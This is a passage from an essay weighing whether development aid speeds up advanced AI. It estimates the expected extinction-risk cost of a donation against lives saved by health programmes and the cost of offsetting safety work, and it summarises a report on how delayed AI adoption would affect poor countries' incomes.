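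His general argument is also stronger for development than for AI spending. Better hospitals in Nigeria would help with a pandemic and do almost nothing for AI. A gift that raises incomes there will therefore have some effects that make the world safer, along with its tiny effect on AI timelines.

### How much is a lost second worth?

To put a number on the harm, suppose that Yudkowsky was broadly right and that delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8.3 billion people alive, a year of delay would save 83 million lives on average, or about 2.6 lives per second of delay. Nobody can measure how much a delay would change the risk, and it might even increase it.

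A $100 million cash donation brings advanced AI forward by between a fraction of a second and 28 seconds, depending mostly on how long the extra output lasts. An advance of 20 seconds, towards the top of that range, would cause about 50 expected deaths. If the donor instead spends the money on health programmes that save a life for every $5,000, and these raise output by as much as cash would, the programmes save 20,000 lives, about 400 times the expected deaths.

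The donor could also offset the harm by paying for safety work. If $10 billion of such work would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, offsetting the added risk from AI arriving 20 seconds sooner would cost about $6,300.

| Cause of the shift | How much sooner | Expected lives lost | Safety spending to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million donation, extra output received once | 0.6 seconds | 1.6 | $190 |
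| $100 million donation, example used here | 20 seconds | 53 | $6,300 |
| $100 million donation, extra output lasts for ever | 28 seconds | 74 | $8,900 |
| One extra point of growth in all developing economies for ten years | 2.6 days | 590,000 | $71 million |

These figures count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley show in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that counting only those people is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. But extinction would also prevent all future lives, and counting those can reverse the comparison with health charity. The 20-second shift does more harm than the 20,000 saved lives do good if extinction would end or prevent more than about 3.2 trillion lives. At today's birth rate, that many people would be born in about 24,000 years, so anyone who cares about future people as much as present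 ones and expects humanity to last that long should take the harm seriously.

Offsetting the effect on AI risk costs $6,300 however many future people the donor counts, because counting them makes the lost seconds and the safety work matter more by the same factor. A donor who moved $6,300 from health to safety would cancel the whole effect and save one or two fewer people out of 20,000.

The $10 billion figure is only a guess. If safety work costs 100 times as much for the same result, the offset rises to $630,000, which is still less than 1% of the donation. The offset could cost even more if Yudkowsky was right that safety research needs time more than money. In that case, the donor might do better to fund political work to slow AI down.

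On the same assumptions, though, spending the whole $100 million on AI safety would save 830,000 expected lives among people now alive, compared with 20,000 from health programmes. If safety work costs 100 times as much as assumed, it would save only 8,300, and health programmes would do better unless future generations count. The choice therefore depends on how much safety the money can buy, and the 50 lives lost to a slightly earlier AI hardly affect it.

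A year's delay may also be worth less than one percentage point, because people would face other dangers during that year. The 0.1% yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example would cancel a tenth of the benefit. In the comments on the 2019 draft, Trammell used 1% a century, which would cancel only a hundredth. Illness and old age could matter more. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 15 million more deaths.

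### What AI could do to poor countries

AI may affect poor countries far more than they affect AI. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, 2026) estimates what would happen if AI made rich economies grow much faster and poor ones adopted it later.

The essay treats an economy as a long list of tasks, from driving trucks to filing taxes. As machines take over more of them, growth speeds up until it reaches 18% a year under full automation. Rich countries reach full automation in 15 years. Poor countries follow the same path ten years behind, partly because low wages make robots and AI software poor value there. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces earns $65,000, but not in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, where a worker earns $2,000. If machines are ten times less competitive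 with workers in a poor country and their cost halves every three years, they become competitive there about ten years later.

A ten-year delay matters so much because growth is so fast. After 25 years, average incomes in developing economies would be about a fifth of what they would have been with immediate AI adoption, though most people there would still be richer than today. Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the delay at $42.6 trillion of income, which it treats as equivalent to saving 115 million lives.

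These figures depend on AI and robots being able to do nearly all work, including farming and building. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. If robots lag behind AI, poor countries might even gain by specialising in physical work. But the development researcher Rasmus Andersen thinks it is too hopeful to assume a fixed delay, because many poor countries never fully adopted earlier technologies such as electricity. AI might also prevent poor countries from becoming rich by starting with low-wage factory work, as a few countries did.

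The length of the delay matters for the original worry because growth now could shorten it. A country with reliable electricity, good internet connections and skilled managers can use AI sooner. On Coefficient Giving's figures, each second cut from the delay is worth about 3.6 lives, so a $100 million donation that shortened it by 15 seconds would make up for bringing advanced AI forward by 20 seconds.

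The same is true of a decade of faster growth across all developing economies. Bringing advanced AI forward by 2.6 days would lead to the expected loss of 590,000 lives on the assumptions used here. Shortening the delay in adopting it by two days would be worth slightly more than those lives. The higher incomes are worth far more, even without any benefit from AI. By Coefficient Giving's method of valuing income, one year in which people in developing economies earn 10% more does as much good as saving about 8 million lives.
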